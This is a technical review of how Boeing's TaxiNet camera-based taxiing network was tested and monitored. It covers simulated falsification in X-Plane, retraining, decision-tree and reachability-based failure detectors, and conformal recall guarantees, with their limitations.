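TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that Boeing developed for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It estimates two numbers from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the runway centreline. The heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. The version in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) has 24 layers, including five convolutional layers, which are suited to images.

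A handwritten controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle. It has no other information about the aircraft's position, so errors in the estimates cause steering errors. If the network estimates that an aircraft on the centreline is 3 metres too far right, the controller steers left, and if the error persists, the aircraft settles about 3 metres off the line.

The tests run in closed loop in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator that renders the camera images and simulates the aircraft's motion. The X-Plane Connect add-on lets VerifAI set the weather, time and starting position before each run and read the aircraft's true position during the run.

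Studies of this system use different limits on the cross-track error. Boeing asked for 1.5 metres, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) allows 2 metres, and the monitor study allows 2.5 metres. The 2020 study treats the limit as a performance objective that serves safety, since an aircraft near the centreline is less likely to run off the side. An aircraft can exceed any of these limits and stay on the runway, so it helps to know how many of the runs that violated the requirement also left the runway.

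### The falsification study

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues ran the first search in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). Boeing gave the Berkeley team the network without describing the training images, so the team did not know where the gaps in those images were. After the first round of experiments, Boeing disclosed the training parameters. The team then trained its own copy of the network and repeated the experiments, to rule out effects of differences between the two laboratories' computers. The published numbers come from this copy, which behaved much like the original.

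Each run lasted 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, the requirement gave it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres and then required it to stay there. With the usual rules for "always" and "eventually", and with $d(u)$ for the distance from the centreline at time $u$, the robustness value is

$$
\rho = \max_{0 \le t \le 10}\; \min_{t \le u \le 30} \bigl(1.5 - d(u)\bigr) = \min_{10 \le u \le 30} \bigl(1.5 - d(u)\bigr).
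$$

The second form follows because a later $t$ leaves fewer moments to check, so $t = 10$ always gives the highest value. The value is therefore the smallest margin between second 10 and second 30. An aircraft that reaches its largest drift, 2 metres, at second 25 scores −0.5.

The team simulated more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs. TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of them, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%.

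To find the causes, Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness value against each semantic feature. TaxiNet tracked the line well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, which they attributed to dim light. The starting position mattered mostly between 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, where the aircraft veered off completely and robustness fell to about −30. The airport map showed another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, and neither the centreline nor the edge markings were visible in images from that spot.

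The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Brightness could not be the reason, since TaxiNet performed very well at noon. The team compared images from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. The shadow was much fainter under cloud.

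To test this explanation, they fixed the aircraft's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, once with X-Plane drawing shadows and once without. Performance fluctuated strongly in the afternoon with shadows, but the fluctuations disappeared without them. A road or runway test could not have made this comparison, because testers cannot remove shadows outdoors without changing the sunlight.

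In a second intervention, the team reran the counterexamples with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the controller was sound and all the failures came from perception.

### Retraining the network

Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions of TaxiNet on images from their scenario program, keeping the size of the training set unchanged:

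| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes (Halton) | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes from the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

With about 4,000 runs per network, sampling error alone is roughly one percentage point either way for the values near 82%, so the first two retrained networks are about equal on the requirement. The drop in runway departures from 3.9% to 0.6% is far too large to be sampling error. However, it compares one trained network with another, and a second training run on the same kind of images might give different figures.

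Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, and with it the problem with shadows, but the intersection remained difficult. For the last network in the table, the team increased the share of scenes around the intersection from 20% to 50%. The aircraft then rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed by several metres, and it did worse on the rest of the runway than with the other two retrained networks.

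Adding failure cases to an existing training set worked even less well. The team added 20% more data to the training set of the network trained on random scenes. The network met the requirement in 85% of runs when the added scenes were also random, and in 82%, no better than before, when they came from regions where a cross-entropy search had found failures. The rate fell to 73% when the team added only images of the intersection.

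Even the best version failed in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. They describe TaxiNet as a simple prototype that nobody meant to deploy. A system with that failure rate would need a monitor.

### Turning simulated runs into training data

Torfah and colleagues built such a monitor from 500 simulations of the same runway program. Their network was also trained on X-Plane images, and shadows still confused it. The monitor had to decide from the conditions whether to use the autopilot or switch to manual control. To learn this, an algorithm needs examples that pair inputs with the correct verdict. Turning a simulated run into such examples involves several choices.

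The monitor may use only what the aircraft can observe in operation, which excludes the true position that the simulator records. Torfah and colleagues also advise leaving out observable data that are untrustworthy. For TaxiNet, they suggest using the weather and the time of day rather than the camera images and the network's own output. If the images cause the network to make an error, a monitor that relies on them might fail at the same time.

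Since the alarm has to come early, Torfah and colleagues skip a prediction horizon of 5 time steps and look at the 10 steps after it. The verdict is "safe" if the requirement holds in at least 8 of those 10. Writing $\varphi(k) = 1$ if it holds at step $k$ and 0 if it does not, the label at step $t$ is

$$
\ell(t) = \text{safe} \quad\text{if}\quad \sum_{k=t+6}^{t+15} \varphi(k) \ge 8, \qquad \text{otherwise unsafe.}
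$$

For simplicity, suppose a step is good whenever the aircraft is within 2.5 metres of the centreline, and the aircraft crosses this limit at step 40 and stays outside. The label at step 26 depends on steps 32 to 41, of which two are bad, so it is still "safe". The label at step 27 depends on steps 33 to 42, of which three are bad, so it is "unsafe". An ideal monitor would therefore raise its alarm 13 steps before the aircraft crosses the limit. The purpose of the 8-out-of-10 rule is to keep the label from changing when the aircraft strays for only two steps and returns.

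The horizon replaces the deadline $t^*$, but the labels record only what happened with TaxiNet in control, so they cannot show whether the fallback would have had enough time.

Torfah and colleagues cut each run into short overlapping windows, so that the monitor does not depend too heavily on how the run began or on events long past. They use skid marks to show why the length of the history matters. TaxiNet recovers from a small patch, but a long stretch can cause a series of errors that takes the aircraft off the runway. A monitor given only a single step cannot distinguish a small patch from a long stretch.

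Two windows with identical inputs can end differently. Before training, the designer can cautiously label all such windows unsafe or average their robustness values. Otherwise, the learning algorithm has to tolerate contradictions. Exact algorithms, which look for the simplest monitor that agrees with every example, handle both contradictions and large numbers of possible inputs badly. Even a coarse division into 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 rain levels, 8 starting positions and a yes/no flag for skid marks gives 6,144 combinations, more than twelve times the number of simulations.

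Torfah and colleagues used decision trees instead. A tree asks a series of simple questions, such as whether it is after noon and whether the sky is clear, and each branch ends in a group of similar windows with one verdict for all of them. They weighted the errors so that the learner preferred false alarms to misses. If a miss costs $w$ times as much as a false alarm, and a share $p$ of the windows in a group is unsafe, staying quiet costs $wp$ per window and raising an alarm costs $1 - p$. The tree should raise an alarm when

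$$
p > \frac{1}{1 + w}.
$$

With equal costs the threshold is 50%. With $w = 4$, to pick a number, it drops to 20%.

### The first monitor and the skid marks

The first monitor received the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and heading. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, and far fewer on very cloudy afternoons. It had no input for shadows, but a clear afternoon sky predicted them well. Training the tree recovered the same pattern that the earlier team had found by studying plots.

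Torfah and colleagues did not reproduce all of the earlier study's findings. They mention no concentration of alarms in the early morning, when the 2020 network had failed consistently, or for starts near the runway intersection. The looser limit of 2.5 metres may explain some of the difference, and their network may also have had different weaknesses.

They then reran the simulations with the monitor switched on and able to hand over control. In many runs the monitor missed the hazard, and the aircraft still strayed from the centreline and left the runway, near the markers 1,000 feet (305 metres) from the start of the runway. Black skid marks covered a long stretch of the white centreline there, and TaxiNet produced wrong estimates.

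The first monitor was unlikely to catch them because its inputs barely change over a short run, so its output stays the same throughout. It can flag a clear afternoon as unsafe for taxiing, but it cannot detect when the aircraft reaches a bad stretch of runway on a cloudy morning.

The starting position did give some information, because an aircraft that starts shortly before the markers will soon reach them. A tree might have used this with enough data. But if only starts within a stretch of, say, 100 metres are dangerous, they cover 5% of the 2,000-metre range, or about 25 of the 500 runs, spread over all kinds of weather. The starting position would also be useless in normal service, where an aircraft may taxi the whole runway from a single start.

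Penalizing misses more heavily would not have been a good remedy either. Suppose that 5% of the windows in the tree's group for cloudy mornings are unsafe, all because of skid marks. The monitor would raise an alarm for that group only if a miss were penalized more than 19 times as heavily as a false alarm. It would then stop the aircraft on every cloudy morning, even though 95% of those windows are safe.

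So Torfah and colleagues also gave the second monitor information about skid marks, in windows of 10 steps. It learned to raise an alarm once the aircraft had driven over marks for 10 steps. In their example run, the fallback then steered the aircraft back to the centre, and control returned to TaxiNet as soon as the marks ended.

Fremont and colleagues had come close to this discovery in the earlier study. They at first varied the position and appearance of a tyre mark, which a custom plugin drew onto the runway, but removed it because its effect on TaxiNet was negligible. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, since one added mark is quite different from a long stretch of marks that hides the line. But a tester who read the first study's finding would have had a reason to leave tyre marks out of the second monitor.

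The active search might not have helped. When Fremont and colleagues ran the cross-entropy sampler for around 1,200 runs on one of the retrained networks, it put about 95% of its probability between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, around the intersection, and 5% on the first 200 metres. The rest of the runway, including the stretch around 305 metres, received about 1%. Skid marks may not have affected that network, but if they did, the sampler would have had very few runs in which to reveal it, because it had already found a worse problem elsewhere.

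### Which inputs would have been enough

The case shows that a monitor cannot respond to a condition that leaves no trace in its inputs, however much data it learns from. In the classification by Dario and colleagues, both versions of the monitor check operating conditions, and such monitors can miss any condition that is not on their list. The skid-mark flag closed one gap, but it may not respond at the runway intersection, where the crossing runway hides the centreline without any skid marks. An input that records whether the centreline is visible would cover both cases.

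Skid-mark information is harder to obtain on a real aircraft than in X-Plane, where the simulator could supply it. An aircraft would need either a map of the marks, which goes out of date as tyres leave more rubber and airports remove it, or a camera to detect them. Using a camera would bring back the images that Torfah and colleagues wanted to keep out of the monitor, although a separate camera or a simpler algorithm might be less likely to fail at the same time as TaxiNet.

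Another approach is to monitor the consequence instead of the cause. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents monitors from Collins Aerospace for the same task, which estimate the cross-track error independently of the network. The preferred monitor integrates the aircraft's GPS-measured speed. A second finds the centreline with conventional edge detection, and a third integrates accelerations when neither of the others is available. The system uses whichever estimate has the highest confidence. If it predicts that the aircraft will stray too far, it slows or stops the aircraft. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

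According to the programme's website, Assured Autonomy, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Collins used badly trained networks to provoke failures. One was trained only on morning images and had to taxi at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

A monitor of this kind needs no list of causes, because it detects the effect of a shadow, a skid mark or an intersection in the same way, as a growing distance from the centreline. However, it reacts later, because the aircraft must already be off course or heading that way. Its parts can also share a weakness with TaxiNet. Skid marks that cover the centreline would probably defeat edge detection too, and the GPS monitor relies on the edge detector to correct its accumulated error. Collins showed successful interventions on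 two kinds of bad network, which is too little to tell how often the monitors would miss a hazard with other causes.

### How much the monitor study shows

Torfah and colleagues report no miss rate for either monitor, although they write that their monitors almost always raise an alarm when necessary. The first monitor let the aircraft leave the runway in "many simulations". They also don't report false alarms or the share of time under manual control. The second monitor caught the skid marks in the run they show, but it would take new simulations to establish how many runway departures it prevented overall and whether new misses replaced the old ones.

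The fallback in these tests was a simple controller that imitates a human, but it took over at once and steered well. A real pilot would react more slowly, and the aircraft would keep drifting in the meantime.

Whether the second monitor's alarm comes early enough depends on the length of a time step, which Torfah and colleagues do not state in seconds. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which still uses the taxiing task as a test case, has the aircraft taxi at 5 metres per second. At that speed and with one-second steps, the aircraft would cover 50 metres of skid marks before the alarm. If it were pointing 5 degrees off course throughout, it would end up more than 4 metres further from the centreline. With steps of a tenth of a second, the drift would be less than half a metre.

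Both the training and the testing took place in X-Plane. The simulated shadow and skid marks are plausible, and real aircraft encounter both, but neither study measured whether TaxiNet reacts to them the same way in photographs of a real runway. Torfah and colleagues used the same simulator and scenario program to train and test the monitor. If X-Plane draws a condition wrongly or omits it, the monitor can't learn about it and the test won't reveal the gap. For example, Fremont and colleagues excluded rain below 25% because X-Plane appeared not to draw it.

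The rule about clear afternoons applies even more narrowly. The camera is on the right wing, so the shadow appears in the picture only when the sun is on one side of the aircraft. If an aircraft taxied the same runway in the opposite direction, its shadow would be in view at other hours, and the rule would raise alarms at the wrong time of day. The sun's angle relative to the aircraft would be a better input than the time of day. Retraining the network can also make the rule obsolete. After Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet to handle shadows, alarms on clear afternoons would mostly have been false. A monitor learned from one version of a network therefore needs new simulations for the next.

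Boeing has since tested automated taxiing on a real aircraft, a single-engine Cessna with pilots on board, at a NASA site in California in 2025 (Boeing, 2025). Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that the system was based on machine learning and that the tests were part of a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Dragos Margineantu, a Boeing co-author of the 2020 study, was among those who presented the company's work on automated taxiing at the agency's conference that August, according to its agenda (EASA, 2025). NASA describes further field tests with Boeing, in which aircraft followed digital taxi routes autonomously while researchers watched sensors for obstacles. Boeing's and NASA's accounts do not mention TaxiNet or give failure rates, so they do not show whether skid marks would mislead a learned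 taxiing system on a real runway.

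## Computing which states lead to failure and training a detector on them

A falsification search simulates one run at a time, so it covers only the starting points it tries. For the taxiing task, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) instead worked backward from failure in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, computing every state from which the camera-based controller would take the aircraft off the runway. Bansal's group later used such states to train a perception monitor, which they call a failure detector, and to guarantee a minimum recall (the share of failures it catches).

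### Working backwards from the runway edge

The aircraft's state consists of its distance from the centreline, its position along the runway and its heading. The aircraft taxis at a constant 5 metres per second and fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centreline. If the time of day and the weather are fixed, the state determines the camera image, which TaxiNet and the controller use to determine how the aircraft turns. Each state therefore leads to exactly one next state, so failures can be traced back to the states that lead to them.

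For example, an aircraft 9 metres right of the centreline has 1 metre to spare. Suppose that TaxiNet's estimate there takes it to 9.5 metres half a second later, and the next estimate takes it to 10.1 metres. The third state is a failure with a margin of −0.1 metres. The other two lead to it, so they also get the value −0.1, although the aircraft is still on the runway. With $l(x)$ for the margin in state $x$ and $x'$ for the next state, the rule is

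$$
V(x) = \min\bigl(l(x),\, V(x')\bigr), \qquad l(x) = 10 - |p_x|,
$$

where $p_x$ is the distance from the centreline.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the continuous-time version of this calculation. Its value function is the smallest margin between the current time $t$ and the end of the period, $T$:

$$
V(x,t) = \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} l\bigl(\zeta_x(\tau)\bigr),
$$

where $\zeta_x(\tau)$ is the state at time $\tau$ of an aircraft that starts in $x$. This is the robustness value of a run, computed for all starting states at once. It satisfies the equation

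$$
\min\Bigl\{ \tfrac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \nabla V \cdot f\bigl(x, \hat\pi(x)\bigr),\; l(x) - V(x,t) \Bigr\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x).
$$

Here $\hat\pi(x)$ is the turning rate that the controller commands in state $x$, and $f$ describes how the aircraft then moves. The first term is the rate at which $V$ changes along the aircraft's path. It is zero while the worst moment lies ahead, because the smallest margin stays the same until then. The second term is zero when the worst moment is now. The states with $V \le 0$ form the backward reachable tube, which is the set of all starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway within the period.

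Solving the equation normally requires a formula for $\hat\pi$, but there is no formula for the camera images it depends on. A numerical solution on a grid needs only the turning rate at each grid point. Chakraborty and Bansal used 101 values for each of the three dimensions, which gives 1,030,301 states. X-Plane rendered the image for each state, and TaxiNet and the controller converted it into a turning rate. The method renders each state once, whereas simulated runs need a new image at every step.

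The computation took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every state, at 6 seconds per run, would have taken 67.5 days. They put the number of states at about 100,000, but 67.5 days is the time needed for about a million, the size of the grid. The comparison also overstates the time saved, because a falsification search would not try every state.

### Failures that the tube exposed

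At 110 metres along the runway, the morning tube was unusually large on the right side. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from that region and found that TaxiNet mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off. The aircraft taxied correctly when they covered the marking in the images with a runway-coloured patch, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see.

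Darkness had the opposite effect at 190 metres. Some starts near the left edge were safe in the morning but failed at night, because the centreline itself was hard to see. The tube was larger on the right of the runway than on the left, because the camera on the right wing shows less of the runway when the plane is on that side.

Random search needed 145 runs on average to hit the marking failure once. At 6 seconds per run, that is about 15 minutes, compared with 6.5 hours for the tube, so random search was better for finding one example. But a single failed run does not show how far the dangerous region extends, and the tester still has to work out the cause. The tube outlines the whole region, and overlaying the morning and night tubes shows where lighting matters.

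The same approach worked for a wheeled robot that navigates an office by camera. The robot tried to drive through gaps too narrow for it, and it treated a glass door as open space. It also steered into one wall, but stopped doing so after Chakraborty and Bansal changed that wall's colour to match another wall.

### Replacing the grid with a network

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The office robot's state has five dimensions, and even a grid coarser than the aircraft's, with 51 × 51 × 21 × 21 × 21 points, contained 24 million states. The computation took 6.5 days, including six for rendering and running the network. With 101 values per dimension, as for the aircraft, the grid would contain 10.5 billion states, and rendering at the same speed would take about seven years.

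One solution is to drop a dimension from the state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* describes the taxiing aircraft only by its distance from the centreline and its heading. The same state can then produce many different images, because a marking may or may not be in view.

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) kept all three dimensions and added time of day and cloud cover. They replaced the grid with DeepReach, a method that trains a neural network to approximate $V$. Training needs no solved examples. It penalises how far the left-hand side of the equation is from zero and how far the value at the final time is from $l(x)$. The tubes have a 10-second horizon and cover morning, evening and night under clear and overcast skies. They trained a separate network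 for each of the five runways because training a single one for all of them was unstable.

| Method | Time for the taxiing task with lighting and clouds |
|---|---|
| DeepReach | about 15 hours, including 2 hours of training |
| Grid | about 19 hours |
| A simulated run from each of a million states | about 70 days (estimate) |

The saving over the grid is small here, although Chakraborty and colleagues expect it to grow with more dimensions. But the network gives no bound on its error at any particular state.

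The learned tubes reproduced the failures caused by the marking, the darkness and the camera position. Clouds made little difference, because TaxiNet's preprocessing averages out most of the change in colour. The aircraft's own shadow also had little effect, although it was a main cause of failure in the Berkeley studies. Both the networks and the requirements differ from those in the Berkeley studies. A shadow that pushed the aircraft 3 metres off the centreline would violate the Berkeley limits but not a limit of 10 metres.

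The tubes cover only the conditions the researchers listed, and only positions from 100 to 250 metres along each runway. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* similarly assumes that experts can name the environmental factors that matter most.

### Turning the tube into training labels

Checking whether a state lies inside the tube requires the aircraft's true position, which TaxiNet is supposed to estimate, so the tube can't serve as a monitor by itself. But it can label images for training a monitor that uses only the camera. The program picks a random state and condition, X-Plane renders the image, and the program labels it a failure if the state lies inside the tube.

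Chakraborty and colleagues produced 240,000 training images this way, from three airports in the morning and at night. On these images, they fine-tuned EfficientNet-B0, a standard image classifier, to estimate the probability of failure. Unlike the first Berkeley monitor, this detector can respond to any marking in view, but it receives the same images as TaxiNet.

A simpler rule would label an image a failure whenever TaxiNet's estimate is far from the true value. Chakraborty and colleagues compared this rule with the tube and found that the aircraft recovered from some states where TaxiNet's error was large, while in other states a small error grew into a runway departure. Changing the error threshold only changed which states were mislabelled. They also trained five copies of TaxiNet and treated disagreement between them as a sign of failure, but in some dangerous states all five gave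 similar wrong estimates. A third method, SCOD, which measures how unusual an input is for the trained network, missed many failures on the left half of the runway. The paper presents these comparisons as maps of the state space and does not report recall for detectors trained on the alternative labels.

The tube labels also include some failures that perception did not cause. In the 2022 study, Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the tube for a perfect perception network and found that some starts near the runway edge still failed because the aircraft could not turn in time. Flagging these runs counts as a correct detection even though they are not perception hazards, and an image taken close to the runway edge is probably easy to recognise.

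*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) uses reachability to find states from which the system will fail whatever the controller does. Like the Berkeley labels, labels based on these states don't account for whether an alarm would still help. A first alarm in one of these states agrees with the label but comes too late to prevent the failure.

### Setting the threshold to guarantee recall

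In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) trained the group's first detector, which had no guarantee, on labels from grid-based tubes. On evening images, which were absent from its training data, it caught 90% to 97% of the failures, depending on the airport and the clouds.

The 2024 version sets the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a separate set of labelled examples for calibration. To guarantee recall, the calibration uses only failure images. Each gets a score of 1 minus the detector's estimated probability of failure, so a high score means that the detector came close to missing it. For $n$ failure images and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the cut-off $\hat q$ is the score at position

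$$
k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil
$$

when the scores are in ascending order. The detector raises an alarm if its estimated probability is at least $1 - \hat q$.

With 999 failure images and $\alpha = 0.005$, the cut-off is the 995th lowest score. A new failure image drawn in the same way is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th when added to the set, so it has at least a 99.5% chance of scoring no higher than the cut-off and triggering an alarm. This guarantee holds for any detector, but a poor one meets it only by raising many false alarms.

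Chakraborty and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.005$ and obtained $\hat q = 0.981$ from a calibration set of 40,000 images, so the detector raises an alarm whenever it estimates the probability of failure at 1.9% or more.

They tested it on evening images from the three training airports and two new ones:

| Airport | In training | Recall, clear / overcast | Accuracy, clear / overcast |
|---|---|---|---|
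| Grant County (KMWH) | yes | 99.5% / 98.3% | 90.5% / 94.8% |
| Atlanta (KATL) | yes | 99.9% / 99.8% | 94.3% / 97.9% |
| Eielson (PAEI) | yes | 99.2% / 98.7% | 98.8% / 98.9% |
| Newark (KEWR) | no | 98.1% / 98.8% | 89.0% / 91.1% |
| San Francisco (KSFO) | no | 99.9% / 99.9% | 72.3% / 70.1% |

Recall fell short of 99.5% in five of the ten conditions. The paper's text reports recall of at least 99.5% for the training airports, but its results show three shortfalls there. At Newark under a clear sky, the detector missed 1.9% of the failures, almost four times the permitted 0.5%.

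Chakraborty and colleagues report accuracy, the share of all images judged correctly, instead of a false-alarm rate. At San Francisco under a clear sky, the detector misjudged 27.7% of the images but missed only 0.1% of the failures, so nearly all of its mistakes were false alarms. The false-alarm rate is higher than 27.7% because it is a share of the safe images only. If a quarter of the images were failures, for example, the detector would have raised an alarm on about 37% of the safe ones.

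### What the guarantee does not cover

The ranking argument assumes that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. The evening images break this assumption because the calibration set contained no evening scenes and no images from the two new airports. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against expecting exactly 99.5% in these tests.

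They then added test images to the calibration set and recalibrated. Average recall rose from 99.2% to 99.5%, but four of the ten conditions stayed below 99.5%. At San Francisco, accuracy dropped to 67.0% under a clear sky and 64.8% under cloud. The remaining recall shortfalls are consistent with the theory because the guarantee applies to the whole pool of images, not to each airport.

For the same reason, a detector can meet the guarantee and still miss every failure of one kind. Suppose 40 out of 10,000 failure images show yellow lines on the runway. The detector could miss all 40 and still have a recall of 99.6%. Chakraborty and colleagues found a test runway whose yellow lines caused TaxiNet to make errors. No training runway had such lines, and the detector predicted these failures poorly.

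Most of the detector's mistakes lay near the edge of the tube, where almost identical images can precede opposite outcomes. Failures there are often mild, but an aircraft can stay near the tube's edge for a whole run. One that will cross the runway edge by 10 centimetres, for example, has a value of −0.1 all the way there. The detector could then be wrong on image after image, so a miss rate of 0.5% per image would not mean 0.5% per run.

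The guarantee from simulated images applies on a real runway only if real and simulated images are exchangeable, which nobody has shown. Calibrating on real images would solve this in principle, but at $\alpha = 0.005$ the formula requires at least 199 failure images, and consecutive frames from one run are too alike to count separately. To label an image as a failure, testers would have to leave TaxiNet in control until the aircraft ran off the runway, or rely on a simulator to predict the outcome. Chakraborty and colleagues mention real measurements as an alternative to simulated data but note the cost of using hardware in dangerous situations.

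### The fallback

The fallback lowers the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second for every image that triggers an alarm, so the aircraft eventually stops if the alarms continue. Under TaxiNet alone, the tube filled 25.75% of the state space. Gupta and colleagues reduced this to 18.24% with the first detector and this fallback, and to 14.83% with the calibrated detector, 42% less than without a monitor. The system processed 25 images per second with the detector and 33 without it.

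Part of this gain may come only from delaying failures. If every image triggers an alarm at 25 images per second, the aircraft takes 20 seconds to stop and covers 50 metres. If it keeps pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline, it drifts almost 9 metres sideways in that time. The tubes in the 2024 study cover only the next 10 seconds, so an aircraft that leaves the runway after 12 seconds counts as safe.

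A second fallback steers by GPS while the alarm is on. The simulated GPS reading was the true state plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 1 metre for position. The tube shrank considerably, though Chakraborty and colleagues give no figure.

Retraining TaxiNet on failure images from Grant County shrank the tube by 20%, but at Atlanta the new network was worse than the old one from some starting positions.

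### Extensions to traffic and worst-case errors

Traffic makes the backward computation harder, because the next state also depends on what other drivers do. If the method assumes that any of them might swerve at any time, it marks much of the road as dangerous. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) rejects this assumption as too conservative and uses predictions of likely behaviour instead. Its monitor, SPARQ, scores the car's planned path and proposes a safer one if necessary. SPARQ was trained on recorded drives from which a vehicle had been deleted to imitate a missed detection. It had false-positive and false-negative rates of 8.1% and 8.5%, and ran 42 times per second. SPARQ relies on a separate perception monitor to report roughly where the missing vehicle is, so it can't correct a miss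 that the other monitor fails to detect.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) returned to the taxiing aircraft. They assumed that the perception error takes the worst possible value within fixed bounds at every moment, which removes the need to render an image for every state. Each computation then takes at most 2 seconds. With bounds that cover up to 99.68% of the errors measured on X-Plane test images, they proved that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds. With bounds that cover 99.7%, the proof fails for the original controller but succeeds for controllers with other steering settings.

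The proof excludes errors outside the 99.68% bounds, but a 20-second run at 25 images per second has 500 images, so on average one or two of them would have such an error. One such error does not necessarily cause a failure, but the proof does not cover a run that contains one.

In a second case, Lin and colleagues simulated a rover navigating in the dark. Its position error grows until it switches on its headlights. They compared reachability with 10,000 random runs from each starting state. The random runs missed many unsafe states, and the estimates from them settled after a tenth of the runs, so more runs would hardly have helped. A collision may require errors that push the rover the same way for several seconds, which random draws seldom produce. The comparison did not include a guided search like those VerifAI offers.

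Lin and colleagues also computed how long the rover can drive in the dark before switching on its headlights would come too late. They calculated this alarm deadline, $t^*$, in advance for every starting state instead of rerunning each failed simulation. They assumed that the headlights immediately reduce the position error to zero.

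## Driving monitors that are retrained on the hazards they missed

A simulation run that exposes a missed hazard can also serve as a training example. Several groups have built loops that run a monitor in simulation, collect its errors, retrain it on them and test the new version. Most of this work concerns cars.

### Tests without a search

SelfOracle (Stocco and others, 2020) is an early driving monitor that predates the practice of retraining monitors on hazards they missed. It predicts that the car is about to misbehave when an autoencoder's reconstruction error for the sensor input is high. Its developers tested it in a driving simulator under conditions they had chosen beforehand and did not search for hazards it missed. It is still a common baseline, for example in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025).

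In 2022, Antonante and others tested fault detection in a simulated version of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They recreated perception faults by hand, so they knew what had gone wrong and could easily check the detector's output. However, this method covers only the faults that testers think of.

### The Berkeley loop

Torfah and colleagues reran the simulations with their taxiing monitor switched on and found the skid marks that it had missed. In 2022, the Berkeley group turned this kind of check into a repeated procedure for learning the limits of a system's operational design domain (ODD). *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, restates the definitions and tests a variant.

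The method defines the ODD by what the monitor can observe. Let $\sigma$ be a sequence of observations, $d$ the prediction horizon and $\varphi$ the safety requirement. The sequence lies inside the ODD if every run $\tau$ that could have produced it stays safe for the next $d$ steps, however it continues:

$$
\forall \tau, \tau' :\quad \mathrm{obs}(\tau) = \sigma,\; |\tau'| = d \;\Rightarrow\; \tau\tau' \models \varphi .
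$$

If two runs look identical to the monitor and only one ends in a crash, the sequence lies outside the ODD and the monitor should raise an alarm for both. Cluitmans points out that this strict definition requires an alarm even if only 0.1% of the possible continuations end in a violation, which may cause more disruption than it is worth.

Nobody can list all the sequences inside the ODD, so the loop approximates the set from simulated runs:

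1. Simulate runs from a Scenic program, cut them into short windows and label each window by whether the requirement holds $d$ steps later.
2. Train a decision tree on the labelled windows.
3. Run new simulations with the tree as the monitor and compare its verdicts with what happened.
4. Add the misses and false alarms to the training data and return to step 2.

The Berkeley group calls both kinds of error counterexamples, so the word covers more than runs that violate the safety requirement. The loop repeats only the training, so a person still has to add any input the monitor lacks, such as the skid-mark flag.

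### A car and a parked car

Cluitmans tested the retraining loop on a car that has to avoid a parked car. The monitor received two distances to the parked car, the rates at which they changed, and the steering angle, each over five time steps. It had to predict a collision one second ahead, and the car braked when the monitor raised an alarm. Each of the 50 rounds added 2,000 runs, for a total of 100,000 per scenario.

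In the easiest scenario, the monitor's inputs also included whether both cars were in the same lane, and the cars collided only if they were. The tree learned this rule at once and no collisions occurred. In the next scenario, Cluitmans removed the lane information. The collision rate dropped to almost zero after about 20 rounds, while the share of runs with an alarm stayed roughly constant. In all the remaining collisions, the alarm came late or not at all, so the brakes worked whenever the alarm came early enough.

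In the hardest scenario, the car pulled out of a parking space behind the parked car. Collisions were rare, but the share of runs with an alarm rose to nearly 100% in some rounds. Cluitmans attributes the rise to overfitting and judges that the monitor was better in the early rounds than at the end. A tester should therefore keep every version and choose the best one, which may not be the last.

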